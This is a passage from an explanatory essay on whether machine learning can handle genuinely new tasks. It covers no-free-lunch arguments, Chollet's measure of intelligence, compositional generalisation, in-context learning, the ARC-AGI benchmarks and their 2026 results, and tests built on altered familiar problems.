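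Suppose someone has tried six kinds and disliked them all. Four of the 256 labellings agree with these results, one for each way of labelling the remaining two kinds. One learner predicts that the person will dislike those two as well, while a contrarian learner predicts that the person will like both. The table shows how many of the two each learner gets right.

| True labels of the two unseen kinds | Predicts N, N | Predicts T, T |
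|---|---|---|
| N, N | 2 | 0 |
| N, T | 1 | 1 |
| T, N | 1 | 1 |
| T, T | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Both learners average one right out of two, as would a professional oatmeal taster, a learner that predicts one of each, or someone tossing a coin.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) states the general result. If there are n possible inputs and k possible labels, and the learner has seen m inputs, then k^(n−m) labellings still fit the data. Each possible label for an unseen input appears in exactly k^(n−m−1) of them. With n = 8, k = 2 and m = 6, four labellings remain, and any given unseen kind is tasty in two of them.

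Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same count applies when people appeal to their experience of which ways of learning work. If we treat each learning problem that someone has solved as a single data point, every possible answer to the next problem is still equally common among the possibilities.

The same limit applies to evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine creatures born with a fixed response to each of 19 inputs. The creatures face one input a day, and any that respond wrongly die. After three days, every survivor responds correctly to three inputs. But if the original population contained all possible sets of responses in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 will respond correctly to a new input on the fourth day. Selection can improve on chance only if some sets of responses were already more common than others in the population. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that this was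 true of real evolution, because simple mechanisms arise more often than complicated ones when molecules rearrange themselves.

### Why the theorem loses its force

The averages in the oatmeal table count all four labellings equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that nothing supports this choice and that it can be seen as "an explicit assumption that learning is impossible".

The result changes when some labellings are more likely than others. Suppose the unseen kinds are both bad with probability 0.7, and each of the other three labellings has probability 0.1. The learner that continues the pattern now averages 0.7 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.6 right answers, and the contrarian averages 0.4. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives the general form of this calculation, in which a learner's performance depends on how well its biases match the actual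 probabilities of the different problems.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems are far from equally likely. They measure structure by how much data can be compressed. At most about one random string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more, because there are too few short programs to produce more such strings. Yet they greatly compressed the labels of standard image datasets and of most of the data tables they tried, which would be practically impossible if the labels were random.

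They also found that neural networks tend to favour simple patterns, even outside the fields they were designed for. When they rearranged tables of data on airline delays and advertisement clicks into the shape of images, networks built for vision fitted the correct labels better than random ones. GPT-3 gave simple number sequences much higher probability than complicated ones, and even untrained language models with random weights showed some of the same preference. The researchers point out that fields such as vision and language once had their own hand-built methods, and that transformers now work well in both.

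Ebtekar and colleagues accept much of this but point out that it doesn't answer Hume, because arguing that simple patterns will keep working since they have worked so far is itself an induction. Their own defence uses Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor that combines the predictions of all possible programs and gives shorter programs more weight. In their version, the programs can consult everything the learner already knows. They prove that a rival can do much better only if it contains information about the data that the learner lacks, such as next year's sports results. No computer could run this predictor, and the theorem guarantees only that no realistic method would do much better, not that the predictions will be right.

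So neither Hume's problem nor the no-free-lunch theorem supports P3. A sceptic could still argue that people's built-in leanings fit the world while those of machines don't, but that is an empirical claim, and tests on new tasks can count against it.

### Skill that data can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, made the most developed case that such tests must differ from ordinary benchmarks. He distinguished several degrees of generalisation.

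| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases with no uncertainty | A tic-tac-toe program that checks every continuation |
| Local | New cases of a familiar task | Telling cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations across related tasks | Making coffee in a kitchen picked at random |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | People, and possibly some animals |

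Chollet also asks whether a situation is new to the system's developers. Suppose an engineer studies a type of IQ puzzle, works out the method and writes it into a program. The program then solves puzzles of that type that are new to it, but the engineer did the thinking. To show its own ability to generalise, a system must succeed at something that neither it nor its developers had prepared for.

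Chollet argues that developers can use unlimited data to give a system skill at a known task. His argument uses a very simple learner that stores every situation it has met together with a good response. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the response. If someone can generate unlimited practice data for a video game, the stored situations will eventually cover the game so densely that the learner plays superbly, even though its way of generalising is as crude as before.

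Chollet thought the deep-learning systems of 2019 were like this table. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years of play and beaten top players. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

The argument shows that high skill doesn't prove general intelligence. It gives much weaker support to the claim that more data can never produce generality, because networks don't have to generalise in one fixed way. The network that learned clock addition, for example, moved from memorising to a general procedure. Chollet allowed that methods derived from deep learning might generalise more strongly. His verdict on the systems of his time predates GPT-3 and all reasoning models.

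### Intelligence as efficient learning

If skill can be bought, Chollet argues, intelligence is better measured by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In outline, the formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [ value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience) ].

Someone first chooses a range of tasks and decides how much each one matters, which gives the value. Skill is the level that the learner reaches by the end of training. (The full formula also averages over the different courses of training that the learner might go through.) Chollet defines the other quantities by the lengths of programs:

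- Generalisation difficulty compares the shortest program that does perfectly in training with the shortest one that does well enough on the test. It is the share of the test program that someone would still have to write, given the training program and the learner's initial state. It is 0 if nothing needs adding.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the learner already contains before training.
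- Experience is the relevant new information that the learner receives in training. Information it already has doesn't count, and neither does noise.

For example, suppose two learners reach a skill of 1 on a task with a value of 1 and a difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.2. A fast learner needs 0.2 of experience and scores 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 1.5. A slow learner needs 1.0 and scores 0.6 / (0.2 + 1.0) = 0.5. An ordinary benchmark would rank them equal. Legg and Hutter's measure, which counts reward across environments, does not divide by priors or experience.

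Chollet concludes that preparing for surprises can require keeping information that seems useless at the time, so the simplest pattern that fits the data is not always the best one to learn. Suppose that on a line, the point −0.75 is labelled false and 0.15 is labelled true. The rule "true if above zero" is very short and fits both points, but it fails if −0.1 turns out to be true. A longer program that kept both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right.

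Chollet's formula, like Legg and Hutter's measure, is a guide that cannot be computed exactly. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, also doubts that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence, though it accepts that such learning is a sign of intelligence. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) raises the problem of comparing inborn knowledge with experience. If people are born with a structure for acquiring language, as some linguists think, children learn words quickly partly because of what they are born with.

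Efficiency matters less for superintelligence than it does in Chollet's definition of intelligence, because a system that learned inefficiently but greatly exceeded the best people in practically every field would still be superintelligent. Chollet would presumably reply that no amount of data covers situations that nobody foresaw. That is a good reason to expect a system that generalises only locally to struggle in such situations, but it doesn't apply to a system that has learned, however inefficiently, to adapt quickly.

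Like Goldfeder and colleagues, Chollet describes people as specialists, though with an unusually wide range, and he accepts that the no-free-lunch theorem applies to them too. Given a map with a few points, people are very good at finding a short route through all of them. When researchers asked for the longest route, people did worse than the crude rule of always going next to the farthest point. The two tasks have almost the same rules, but only finding a short route resembles something people evolved to do.

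### New combinations of familiar parts

New combinations of things the learner already knows are less novel than an entirely new task but more novel than a new photograph of a cat. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn based an influential argument against neural networks on such combinations in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, a property philosophers call systematicity. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained it by supposing that thoughts have parts, like sentences, and that the mind can put the same parts together in different ways. They argued that neural networks have no such built-in structure, so a network might be able to think one of the two thoughts but not the other. If a network turned out to be systematic, they would say that it was merely implementing a symbolic machine.

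In *Generalization without systematicity* (2017), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested neural networks with an experiment called SCAN. A network reads a command such as "walk twice" and has to output the actions WALK WALK. When the researchers divided the commands at random into training and test sets, the networks made almost no mistakes. But they did very badly when the test commands required longer sequences of actions than any in training or used a familiar word in a new way.

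*Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes the best-known version of the test, which concerns the word "jump". The training data contain "walk", "run" and "look" in many different commands, but "jump" only by itself, with the answer JUMP. The network is then tested on "jump twice" and similar commands. People find this trivial. Lake and Baroni point out that someone who learns a made-up adjective, "daxy", can use it at once in any number of sentences. They suspected that networks needed such large training sets partly because they couldn't do this. SCAN is thus evidence both that machines need more examples and that they do worse than people.

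However, the training data do not settle what "jump twice" means. A network that treats "jump" as a word that only appears alone has learned a real pattern in its examples. To pass, it needs a prior bias towards treating "jump" like the other verbs, much as the oatmeal learner needs a bias one way or the other. The 2019 paper supplied one with a network that processes grammar and word meanings separately, which greatly improved the results. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that convolutional networks, the type common in vision, also did better than the original networks, though their remaining errors followed no clear rule. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) replied to Lake and Baroni that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation.

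In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni largely reversed their earlier verdict. Their network acquired its leaning towards systematic generalization through training, by practising on a constantly changing stream of small tasks that each required it to combine known parts in new ways. This is called meta-learning, because the network learns how to learn. The network's systematicity was comparable to that of people, and Lake and Baroni presented this as a successful answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

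This refutes the claim that neural networks cannot be systematic. It doesn't show that they become systematic without the right training, because Lake and Baroni trained theirs for this ability. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still say that the trained network implements a symbolic machine. But they would then give up the part of their argument that would support P3, because P3 is about what trained machines can do, not what to call their inner workings.

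### Learning from examples in the prompt

Language models can also learn after training. Suppose a user invents the word "tasp", writes that tasp 4 is 9 and tasp 10 is 21, and asks for tasp 6. The first example fits both "add 5" and "double and add 1", but the second rules out "add 5", because 10 + 5 is 15. The answer is therefore probably 13. A model that gives this answer has learned a task from two examples without any change to its weights. The examples affect only the network's temporary activity while it reads the prompt, and the model can no longer use them once they are removed from its input.

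Researchers call this in-context learning. Ordinary next-word training can encourage it, because many texts introduce a term or pattern and then reuse it, so a model that learns it from the earlier text predicts the later text better. Ebtekar and colleagues cite studies that compare in-context learning to Bayesian inference, in which a learner starts with many hypotheses and shifts its confidence towards those that fit the evidence. In this comparison, the starting hypotheses come from slow training and the evidence comes from the prompt. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes meta-learning in a similar way. Deep networks begin with weak biases, so they need implausible amounts of data, but training on a wide mixture of tasks can give them a strong bias that speeds up learning on the next task.

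The claim that machines need more examples than people is therefore ambiguous. A language model needs far more words to train on than a child hears, but once trained it may need only two or three examples of a particular task. The relevant number depends on the purpose. A company that wants a model to follow a new filing system cares about the examples in the prompt, whereas a scientist comparing the model with a child also has to count the training text.

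A model can apply what it learns from examples in its prompt to combinations that the prompt doesn't contain. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, a network was first trained on many related tasks. It was then given examples that paired some colours with some animals, and it performed well on new pairings by inferring rules from the examples and combining them. Like people, it learned better when similar examples were grouped than when they were mixed.

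The network's earlier practice need not involve human data. Ebtekar and colleagues describe work from 2024 in which Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained a network entirely on the output of random computer programs. The network learned to predict the rest of a sequence from its beginning, in a way that approximates Solomonoff induction. Aditya Cowsik and colleagues extended the method in 2026 with a program generator that develops alongside the network. These networks did well on inputs they had never seen. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the artificial data can't fully explain this, since by the no-free-lunch theorem the training examples are compatible with any behaviour on unseen inputs. They conclude that the networks must also have had a helpful bias before training began.

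It is less clear how well learning in the prompt works when the task is unlike anything in training. In September 2026 Ebtekar and colleagues still listed this among the difficult settings they hoped their theory would help explain. Success with a few examples can also be hard to interpret, because the model may have worked out a new rule or may have used the examples to select one of the many rules it learned in training. With "tasp", it had certainly seen doubling and adding before.

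In Chollet's formula, the number of examples in the prompt affects only the experience term, and a model's training counts as priors to the extent that it bears on the task. Solving a task from two examples is therefore less impressive the more of the solution the training contained. Nobody can calculate that share for a large model, so researchers have to approximate it by choosing tasks that neither the model nor its developers are likely to have seen, as Chollet tried to do with the puzzles that became ARC-AGI.

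## ARC-AGI, a series of tests made of unseen tasks

Chollet published the first set of these puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, with his 2019 paper. He and Mike Knoop later founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which has added two harder versions and runs a yearly contest. The series is the most direct test of P3's claim that machine learning is useless on new tasks, because each puzzle has its own rule and the foundation keeps the official puzzles secret.

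### A grid puzzle

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver then gets a new input grid and must produce its output. In the invented example below, R is red, G is grey and a dot is an empty cell.

```
         Example 1    Example 2    Example 3    Test
Input    . R .        . . .        . . R        R . .
         . . .        R . .        . . .        . . R
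         . . .        . . G        . . G        G . G

Output   . . .        . . .        . . .        ? ? ?
         . . .        . . .        . . R        ? ? ?
         . R .        R . G        . . G        ? ? ?
```

The first example fits at least three rules. Red cells could move down two rows, they could fall to the floor, or the whole grid could flip upside down. Only falling fits the second example, because the red cell moves one row and a flip would have put the grey cell at the top. In the third, the red cell stops on top of a grey one, so red cells fall until something blocks them. In the test grid, the left red cell drops one row and the right one stays where it is, so the answer is an empty row, then R . R, then G . G.

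Real puzzles have up to 30 × 30 cells and ten colours. They require no language or factual knowledge, only a basic grasp of objects and geometry. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve one, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. Version 2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but requires several steps of reasoning. For example, a pattern in one corner might determine which colour falls, so the solver must interpret the pattern before applying the rule. These puzzles take people about 300 seconds. The foundation tested them on more than 400 untrained people to make sure they were solvable.

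### Games without instructions

Version 3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts. The foundation gives a language model only the prompt "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and instructions for formatting its replies.

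In a public game called LS20, the player carries a symbol and has to make it match a target before running out of energy. One kind of marker rotates the symbol, another changes its colour, and each refuelling station works only once. A newcomer knows none of these rules at first, and each level adds something to learn. The newcomer presses a key, sees something move, touches a marker, notices that the symbol has turned, and eventually guesses what the target is for.

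The foundation designed the games to differ from existing video games and from each other. It rejected a pair as too similar if one program could solve both games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. It published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private, deliberately making the private games harder and different in kind.

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can complete each game, which is a much weaker claim than saying a typical person can complete them all.

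### Counting actions

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the machine needs a, the machine's score for the level is

min(1.15, h/a)².

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by people who completed the level when they first played the game. If the baseline is 20 actions, a machine that takes 25 actions scores (20/25)², or 64%. One that takes 40 actions scores 25%, and one that never finishes scores zero. The cap of 1.15 limits the reward for finding an unintended shortcut.

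Later levels count more toward the score because a player can sometimes pass the first level by luck. The following example uses a hypothetical machine playing a five-level game.

| Level | Human baseline | Machine's actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1/15 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 2/15 | 8.5% |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3/15 | 5.0% |
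| 4 | 40 | 100 | 16% | 4/15 | 4.3% |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0% | 5/15 | 0% |

It scores about 24% for the game despite completing four of the five levels. The overall score is the average over all games. Only actions inside the game count, so a machine can reason for an hour between moves without losing points.

### From zero to a hundred

Language models scored poorly on version 1 for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024, while the winner of the 2020 contest had reached about 20% by trying combinations of hand-written operations. In December 2024, OpenAI's early reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* describes o3 as able to adapt to novel tasks in a way no earlier GPT model had shown.

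Version 2 was hard for machines again. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). Contest entries have to run offline on limited hardware, so they can't use the largest commercial models. A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an account of the results that the foundation released on 4 December. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same winning score.

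Progress on version 3 took months. The results depend partly on the harness, the software that gives a model memory, tools and turns during a test. The standard harness carries forward the notes a model saves. A second kind, which the foundation calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. The March scores in the table come from *ARC-AGI-3*, and the May score comes from Kamradt's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (2026). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) covers GPT-5.6 Sol, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score of Claude Opus 5. The September scores are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores are from Faisal.

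| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games only) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

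In a game of five levels, completing only the easy first level at human speed earns almost 7%, so the models that scored below 1% in March must have failed nearly everything. In September, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

That result refutes the claim that machines always fail on new tasks. It also counts against the claim that they need more examples than people, because each action in these games is a piece of experience and Astra needed fewer actions than people did. But Astra's training was far longer than any person's education, and Chollet's own formula would lower its score for whatever part of that training helped.

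OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so Astra is well ahead of the typical person at this kind of task. A superintelligence would have to beat the best people, and Astra's score doesn't show whether it can. The closest evidence comes from MazeBench, a different test in which players collect gems over tens of thousands of moves. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Schema* that Astra matched the median of the top 50 human players when run inside a harness they built.

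### What the harness contributes

In May, Greg Kamradt of the foundation and colleagues studied 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the models' written reasoning. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the group attributed the models' scores of less than 1% to recurring reasoning errors.

OpenAI looked at GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts in July and blamed much of the confusion on the harness. After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning and left only a record of past moves with brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again on every move, with less and less of the evidence it needed. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose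 from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output.

Memory doesn't explain the whole difference between Sol and Astra, though. Even with its reasoning preserved, Sol scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, while Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness. Astra must be much better than Sol at the games themselves.

Critics of the headline figure focus on the gap between Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. This is correct, and The Next Web, which published the piece, admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. Constantin also notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when the testers set its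 reasoning effort to "none". This is surprising if the adapter helps mainly by preserving reasoning. Perhaps keeping a usable record of the game matters more than thinking longer about each move.

How much a harness undermines a result depends on what the harness contains. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on the rest. In a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without one of these harnesses and 97.1% with it, but in BP35 it scored 0% either way. Such a harness can contain its designers' understanding of particular games, so the foundation excludes these results from its official leaderboard.

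A provider adapter contains no strategy for any game. The Decoder reported that Chollet responded to OpenAI's results by saying that settings are fair if nobody developed them for the test and every customer can use them, although different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue". This rule seems right, because a person taking the test could remember their reasoning between moves, and nobody would consider that cheating. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, but the adapter better shows what a complete system can do on a new task.

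### How the winning systems work

Most of the strong systems guess a rule, check it against the examples, and revise it. Chollet and colleagues call this a refinement loop and describe its emergence as the defining theme of 2025. In the falling-cells puzzle, a system might first write a program that flips the grid. The program fails on the second example, so the system rewrites it to make red cells fall to the floor. That version fails on the third example, where the red cell stops early. The system then rewrites the program so that red cells fall until something blocks them. This version reproduces all three outputs, so the system applies it to the test grid.

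*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry of this kind that scored 87.22% on version 2's public leaderboard. Several copies of an open-source language model write and test programs in separate workspaces, and another step inspects their solutions and revises the proposed answers. Other systems briefly train on the puzzle itself. The 2025 winner did this with a model of only 4 billion weights, after first training it on artificial puzzles.

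In version 3, nobody supplies the examples, so the system has to produce them by acting. Schema, the harness that Zeng and colleagues built, makes the procedure explicit:

1. The language model writes the rules of the game as a program that predicts what the screen will show after each action.
2. The harness runs the program on every move made so far and lists the wrong predictions, and the model corrects the program.
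3. The model picks a target, and the harness searches inside the program for a sequence of actions that reaches it. This costs no actions in the real game.
4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as the screen differs from the prediction.

On the third level of LS20, for instance, the program predicted that the symbol would stay orange, but it turned blue. The harness reported this mismatch to the model, and the report showed that the model's program lacked a rule for changing colours.

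With Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99.2% on the 25 public games, while the same model scored 58.7% in its ordinary coding software. Schema used 57% as many actions as the human baseline. Zeng and colleagues then removed parts of Schema and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games.

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No replay of past moves | 62.3% |
| No search for plans | 59.2% |
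| Rules in ordinary prose | 58.8% |
| No stopping after a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

The last version shows how an agent can fail after learning a nearly correct rule. On the second level of LS20, the model assumed that refuelling stations were reusable. It continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, returned to a spent station and ran out of energy.

This way of playing is hard to describe as answering new cases by their similarity to old ones. A model's suggestions may well come from patterns in its training, but only those that match what happens in the game are kept. The process also fits the weakened form of P2, in which learning needs some way to score attempts, because each prediction is scored against the next screen without a person involved.

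The check is imperfect because a program can agree with every past move and still be wrong about the next level. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026) notes that there is generally no complete test of whether a program captures an unknown game.

Schema's score is open to the reasonable objection that its designers supplied the scientific method and the model only filled in the details. But ARC Prize reports that Astra, with no such harness, turned the games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. In *Tycho*, Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) found that every set-up they tried with the newest models averaged at least 98.68% on the public games, including one that required no program. Writing a program still helped the GPT-6.2 models use fewer actions. The Claude models did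 not write one unprompted, but they used fewer actions when the harness had the program repaired automatically.

The foundation had predicted this in April. It pointed out that chain-of-thought prompting also began as software around a language model, before OpenAI built reasoning into its models.

### Practice on similar puzzles

Perhaps the models have trained on so many similar puzzles that the secret ones are no longer new to them. The foundation believes this happened with versions 1 and 2, and o3 was openly trained on version 1's public puzzles. After such training, a good score is much weaker evidence of how a model would handle something unfamiliar.

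Some small systems show that extensive training isn't always necessary. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on about 1,000 puzzles. These included the examples from the puzzles it had to solve, but not the answers. CompressARC used no earlier training or outside data, and ARC Prize credits it with 20 to 34% on version 1. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network and scored 13.33% on version 2's public puzzles.

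These results are a problem for both sides. They show that a machine can learn a rule from very few examples. But none of these systems can hold a conversation or write a business plan, even though Vakde's beats GPT-4o by a wide margin on version 1. A good score on the grid puzzles alone is therefore poor evidence of general reasoning.

Version 3 is harder to prepare for, because the private games differ in kind from the public ones, but a company could still build thousands of games with the same format, grid and keys, and train a model to explore them. Zeng and colleagues note that no model whose training data ended before the test's release has exceeded 30% on the public games with the basic harness. This would be expected if later models had been trained for the test, though later models are also better at most other things.

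DiG-bench tests the same ability in a different format. Its games consist of short strings of letters, numbers and symbols, and the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. It appeared in August 2026, weeks before Astra's release, which left little time to train for it. With a basic harness and maximum effort, Astra won 19 of the 21 public games, and with Schema it won all of them. So Astra can work out unknown rules outside coloured grids, but this ability may still be limited to small, tidy worlds that respond instantly and where mistakes have almost no consequences.

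### Cost

Astra's run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that set. The foundation paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed, or very roughly $13 to $20 a game. On these figures, the machine was about twenty times as expensive as a person. The score counts only actions, so it leaves out this difference and any reasoning between moves. The foundation acknowledges that reducing all resources to actions was an opinionated choice.

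Astra's high cost doesn't show that it can't reason, though it is a good reason not to use Astra for puzzle games. Costs are also falling. Frieder's system scored 75.56% on version 3's public leaderboard after running on a single graphics processor for nine hours. More reasoning can also make a run cheaper. With the standard harness, Astra cost $48,090 at medium effort and $26,098 at maximum effort, because it solved the games in fewer actions when it thought for longer.

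### Moving goalposts and ARC-AGI-4

Each time machines mastered a version, the foundation produced a harder one. Version 1 lasted five years until o3 mastered it, version 2 lasted less than two years, and version 3 lasted under six months if the result obtained with the adapter counts. Someone who believes machines already reason could fairly complain that no result will ever satisfy the people who write these tests.

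The foundation says openly that it designs each version to measure what remains of the gap between AI and human-level general intelligence, which it calls "definitionally a moving target." Its definition of AGI has changed less than its tests. A system qualifies if it can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation never meant success at one kind of puzzle to be enough, so it did not call Astra's result AGI.

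That defence works for the foundation, but not for everyone who cites its tests. The foundation chooses tasks that people can do and current machines can't, so failure shows that some gap exists but reveals little about how machines do on new tasks in general. For the same reason, success is stronger evidence than it would be on a random selection of tasks. A sceptic who treated scores below 1% in March as proof that machines can't adapt should have changed their mind by September.

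Chollet and the foundation also changed their position somewhat. In *ARC-AGI-3*, they wrote that reasoning models had some ability to adapt to new tasks but were still bound to task-specific training, and that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were well out of reach. The September results suggest that the models are less bound to task-specific training than the paper claimed. They provide little evidence about whether machines can produce such innovation, because every game has a hidden solution that its designer already knows.

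ARC-AGI-4 is supposed to test for that second ability. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release it in the first quarter of 2027 and is targeting what it calls the invention gap, the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. Version 3's $700,000 grand prize for open-source systems remains unclaimed because the best contest entry scored 72.56%.

An invention test will be harder to design than a game. A machine that finds an answer the designers already know has only rediscovered it. If the designers don't know the answer, they need another way to recognise a good idea. They could judge an invention by what it achieves, such as how far a new device travels or how much shorter a new method is. That would reward ideas nobody had thought of, but only where the designers could decide beforehand what to measure.

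## Familiar problems with one detail changed

Sceptics also test machines by taking a familiar problem and changing one detail so that the well-known answer becomes wrong. This is the opposite of ARC-AGI, which uses puzzles that nobody has seen before. Someone who works the altered problem out will adapt, but a system that answers by resemblance to the original will give the old answer.

The idea is older than computers. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions whose answers they didn't know themselves, and the horse began to fail. It had been watching for small movements that questioners made when it reached the right number. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell treats the horse as a cautionary tale and argues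 that researchers should test AI with methods psychologists developed for babies and animals.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) used altered riddles. In one of the originals, a basket holds six eggs and six people take one each, yet an egg is still in the basket. The solver has to notice the hidden assumption that taking an egg means taking it out of the basket, which would leave none. The answer is that the last person took the basket with the egg inside.

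In the altered version, only five people take an egg, so one is left (6 − 5 = 1) and there is nothing to explain. The old answer is also wrong, because if four people carried eggs away and the fifth took the basket, it would contain two eggs. A solver who still says the last person took the basket probably hasn't done the subtraction.

The change must make the old answer wrong without making the problem harder, or a failure might only reflect the added difficulty. It also helps to check whether the wrong answers match the old one, and how well people do on the same problems.

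### Reversed facts and small kiwis

In 2023 Lukas Berglund, Owain Evans and colleagues asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents, changing only the direction of the question. GPT-4 correctly answered 79% of questions that asked for a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. It correctly answered 33% when the question was reversed, as in asking for the name of Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

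Texts about celebrities outnumber texts about their parents, which could explain part of the gap. The researchers therefore also trained GPT-3 and Llama models on invented facts, such as Uriah Hawthorne being the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. When asked who composed it, the models gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. The researchers called this failure the reversal curse. Fascendini and colleagues cite it as evidence that models store associations rather than logical relationships.

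But the same models could reverse a fact that was in their prompt, so they could make the inference but couldn't recall a learned fact in the reverse direction. This follows fairly naturally from next-word training, which raises the probability of the words that come after "Uriah Hawthorne" but not necessarily the probability of the name after the title. In 2024 researchers at Meta reduced the problem by also training on reversed text. People have a milder version of it, for example when they try to recite the alphabet backwards. The Tom Cruise question is no longer a fair test for newer models, because their training data probably includes discussions of it, so a retest would need new invented facts.

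In GSM-Symbolic (2024), Iman Mirzadeh, Mehrdad Farajtabar and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K into templates and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Models' scores varied between versions and were mostly lower than on the originals. Some of that variation is chance, since a model that solves 90% of such problems will typically score about three points above or below its average on any set of 100.

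The stronger result in "GSM-Symbolic" came from adding irrelevant remarks to maths problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Several models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such remarks lowered models' accuracy by 17.5 to 65.7 percentage points. The smallest drop was in o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

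Subtracting the five kiwis is poor reasoning, but it is a good guess because school problems rarely contain a number that the pupil doesn't need. Children make the same guess. Around 1980, French researchers told schoolchildren how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked for the captain's age, and many of the children answered by adding the two numbers.

### The Tower of Hanoi

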